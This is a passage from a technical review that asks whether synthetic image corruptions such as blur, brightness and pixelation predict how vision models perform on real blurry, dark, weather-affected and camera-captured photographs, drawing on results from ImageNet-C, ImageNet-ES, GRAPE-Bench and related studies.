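Brightness and blur are clearly better predictors than noise, but even a correlation of 0.56 accounts for less than a third of the variation between models. The figures also depend on how the tester applies the corruption. When the tester applies corruptions in memory instead of using stored files, the correlation with ObjectNet falls from 0.48 to 0.11 for brightness and from 0.40 to −0.07 for Gaussian blur. The extra compression of the stored files may not explain this difference, because robustness to JPEG compression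 itself has almost no correlation with ObjectNet (0.01).

Taori and colleagues warn that these correlations don't show cause and effect. A baseline ResNet-50 has an effective robustness of −0.36 points on ImageNetV2, and training on brightness or saturation changes barely raises this, to −0.28 and −0.27 respectively. Training on defocus blur gives +1.3, but that model classifies only 31.9% of clean images correctly. Training on pixelation gives +1.2 but lowers clean accuracy by much more than it raises robustness, from 76.1% to 68.5%.

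Saturation is the clearest example. Training cut the model's accuracy loss on saturated pictures from 12 points to 1. On a test that takes the worst result from a group of neighboring video frames, the loss fell only from 19 points to 18. An earlier study by Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under color changes. Taori and colleagues find correlations of 0.1 to 0.5 and give two possible reasons for the difference. The earlier study didn't correct for clean accuracy, which raises both scores, and its video frames hadn't been carefully checked by human experts, as those in the newer test sets were.

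Taori and colleagues did find some successful transfer in their testbed. On the YouTube frames, training on pixelation raised accuracy by 2.0 points and training on JPEG compression raised it by 6.3. This may be because online video is heavily compressed, though they leave the question open. The same training didn't help consistently on the other natural shifts.

### Real blurry photographs

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) tested the claim that gains on synthetic corruptions don't carry over to real images. They collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr by searching for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". They then compared errors on these Real Blurry Images with average errors on ImageNet-C's four main blurs. All the models below are ResNet-50s.

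| Training | Error on synthetic blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65% | 58.7% |
| Adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| Style transfer | 61% | 56.7% |
| Pretraining on a larger ImageNet | 59% | 54.8% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

The training methods rank in nearly the same order in both columns. However, the best method lowers the error by 20 points on synthetic blur and by only 7 on real blur. Except for the adversarially trained network, gains on synthetic blur are about three times as large as gains on real blur. With 1,000 photographs, the small differences between AugMix, DeepAugment and pretraining could be due to chance, but a 7-point gain is too large to be explained that way.

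Better clean accuracy doesn't explain the gain either. In Taori and colleagues' tests, the network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix scored 75.8% on clean ImageNet pictures, slightly below the ordinary ResNet-50's 76.1%. AugMix's overlaid copies can resemble blur, so the gain may come partly from the network having seen similar images in training. A developer who expects blurry photographs would still benefit.

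Several things could make the gain on real photographs smaller. The Flickr photographs may be less blurred than the synthetic ones, which would leave fewer blur-related errors to correct. They may also contain unusual scenes that a network would misclassify even in focus. The photographs have no sharp copies to compare against, so a tester can't separate the errors caused by blur from the rest.

Basart and colleagues found a second counterexample in ImageNet-R, the collection of drawings and other artistic versions. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's error there from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes stayed at about 8%.

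Their other tests gave little support to synthetic training. In one, networks learned to recognize types of business from Street View pictures of storefronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico:

| Training | Same region and camera | Older camera | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2% | 28.6% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 59.1% |

Images from the older camera hardly raised the error, but images from France roughly doubled it with every training method. French storefronts have different architecture and designs, which a model can't learn from blurred or recolored training images. In a test on clothing photographs with changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and occlusion, AugMix raised the average score from 55.1 to 57.3, but it raised the score on ordinary test pictures by slightly more.

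### How the two results fit together

The two groups disagree more about how to summarize the data than about the data itself. When Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their testbed, they confirmed that the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on that dataset. The same training produced no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

This makes sense if a synthetic test measures how well a model copes with particular kinds of damage. Blur removes fine detail whether a lens or a Gaussian filter causes it, so a model that can do without that detail should do better in both cases. Artistic pictures also change texture and fine detail, which probably explains the gain on ImageNet-R. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs with little damage of this kind, so training on blurred images has little to correct. The weak correlation with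 ImageNetV2 is therefore strong evidence against using an ImageNet-C average as a general measure of robustness, but only weak evidence about how models handle blurry photographs.

ImageNetV2 may also be an unusually poor place to look for improvement. Logan Engstrom and colleagues, cited by Basart and colleagues, traced much of the loss to statistical bias in how the new test set was put together. They estimate that correcting for this bias reduces the loss from 11–14 points to 3.6.

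Basart and colleagues conclude that robustness has several dimensions and that no single score can represent it. Their results support this conclusion better than their stronger claim that ImageNet-C is a proxy for real-world robustness, because blur is the only ImageNet-C corruption they compared with a real counterpart.

### Weather and darkness

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared more of the corruptions with real conditions. They trained models on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene, then tested them on Cityscapes pictures with level 3 ImageNet-C corruptions and on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

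| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation between model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues take the first figure as evidence that researchers can rely on synthetic tests. However, they correlate raw scores, so much of the agreement could arise because models that are better on clear daytime pictures also score higher on both the synthetic and real tests. Frost predicts real fog better than synthetic fog does, which suggests something like this is happening.

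The low figure for brightness is easier to understand, because ImageNet-C's brightness function only makes pictures brighter and is therefore a poor substitute for night. Darkening pictures with an AugLy brightness factor below 1 would be closer, but night photographs often also have sensor noise, motion blur and small bright lamps.

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for multimodal models that answer questions about video. It tests 23 models with downloadable weights on driving videos with artificial rain, snow, darkness and fog, and on 572 videos of the real conditions. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat the 8-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Reason2 under all four artificial conditions but lost to it under all four real ones.

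The reversal doesn't necessarily mean that the artificial weather was a poor test of the models' robustness. Over the whole synthetic set, which also includes everyday videos, the two models lost almost the same amount of accuracy (9.7 and 9.8 points). MiniCPM-V led because it was more accurate on the clean videos. The real videos show different scenes and come with different questions, which may suit Cosmos-Reason2 better.

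In the same study, fine-tuning on the artificially degraded videos did help another model, Qwen3.5-9B, which improved from 76.7% to 81.1% on the real ones. Some of the gain may come from practice with this type of question.

### Photographs taken under controlled conditions

A tester who photographs known images has a clean copy of each picture. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them, switching the room lights on and off and varying the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. They call the dataset ImageNet-ES. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on different versions of a small set of pictures.

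| Fine-tuning | Clean pictures | ImageNet-C | Camera captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Simple color changes added | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix added as well | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Crops and flips, with half the pictures replaced by camera captures | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |

Adding DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on the camera captures by 1.3 points. Training on camera captures raised accuracy substantially on new captures but only slightly on ImageNet-C.

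However, in the same paper, a published ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4% on the captures, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The fine-tuning experiment used only about 1,000 source pictures, while the published model had full training and, according to the paper, pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet. Full training with digital alterations may therefore help on real captures even though brief fine-tuning didn't, but the extra pretraining makes the comparison inconclusive.

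The shifts in real captures also vary in strength. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, made by using six lighting settings to photograph images that don't emit light. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the original pictures to 17.6% on the photographs taken with automatic exposure.

Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, showed how much such a figure depends on the set-up. They printed 20 of the same source pictures and photographed them in four new ways. With automatic exposure, accuracy averaged over 12 model configurations was:

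| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ImageNet-ES Diverse captures | 28.4% |
| Small prints, wide view | 53.9% |
| Small prints, zoomed in | 60.9% |
| Large prints, wide view | 86.3% |
| Large prints, zoomed in | 87.6% |

A picture 500 pixels wide is about 2 centimeters across in the small prints, while all the large prints are 13 centimeters wide. With the same source pictures and lighting, print size alone changed accuracy by more than 25 points. Twenty pictures are too few for precise scores, but differences this large on the same pictures are unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the original and new captures is harder to interpret because the lighting also differed.

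A low score on real photographs can therefore come from a harsh set-up, just as a low score on synthetically blurred images can come from a large blur radius. Testers need to report how they took the photographs as carefully as they report AugLy's settings.

### Models trained on web pictures

Models trained on large web collections lose less accuracy on real captures. The table uses results from Baek, Han and colleagues, all for images taken with automatic exposure. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP trained on 2 billion web pictures, and SwinV2-B is a transformer trained only on ImageNet.

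| Model | Parameters | Original pictures | Screen captures | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.0% | 32.1% | 17.6% |
| SwinV2-B | 88 million | 91.9% | 60.0% | 30.8% |
| OpenCLIP-b | 87 million | 94.3% | 66.1% | 38.8% |
| DINOv2-b | 90 million | 93.6% | 74.5% | 44.5% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 94.7% | 84.3% | 62.8% |

The three middle models are about the same size and have similar accuracy on the original pictures, but DINOv2-b beats SwinV2-B by about 14 points on both sets of captures. Accuracy on the original pictures predicts accuracy on the captures less well than it predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2. EfficientNet-B3 scores 88.1% on the original pictures and 62.0% on the screen captures, where it slightly outscores SwinV2-B, a larger model that is more accurate on the originals.

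These figures don't show that an ImageNet-C score would have predicted which web-trained model does best. That prediction is probably getting harder, because the models' ImageNet-C scores have become similar. When scores are close, small quirks of a test can decide the ranking. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C levels off among strong models. The scores of nine models trained on LAION pictures had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other common robustness tests.

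### The four AugLy operations

**Brightness** has many real counterparts, from a cloudy sky to a badly set camera. Of the four operations, robustness to brightness has the highest correlation with ImageNetV2, but training on it barely helps on that dataset. To predict performance in the dark, testers should use brightness factors below 1 and probably add noise. They still need to check the classifier on real photographs, which usually have no clean copies for comparison. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) could not run its main repair test on its 543 real low-light photographs for this reason.

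**Blur** has the best direct evidence, which comes from the Real Blurry Images. A model that does much better than another on synthetic blur will probably also do better on blurry photographs, but by a smaller margin. ImageNet-C's blur score averages four kinds of blur, so a test with only AugLy's Gaussian blur may predict performance on real photographs less well.

**Pixelation** imitates low resolution, as when someone enlarges a thumbnail or crops a distant object out of a photograph. Cameras and most software don't leave hard-edged blocks, so smooth enlargement would often be more realistic. There is little direct evidence on whether pixelation scores predict performance on real low-resolution pictures. *LR0.FM* (2025), a benchmark of low-resolution classification, tests its models on only a few such pictures, taken from Google.

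For edited and reshared pictures, which AugLy was designed for, all three synthetic operations can be nearly identical to the real ones, because people also make these edits with software, such as when they brighten a picture in a phone app. The remaining differences are in the app's formula, the strength people choose, and the resizing and compression that platforms add. A tester can measure these from a sample of real uploads and set the suite to match.

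Pixel shuffling has almost no natural counterpart. The closest is noise from a faulty sensor, which a noise test imitates more directly. Shuffling is still useful as a diagnostic, but including it in an average score would probably make the average predict performance on real photographs less well.
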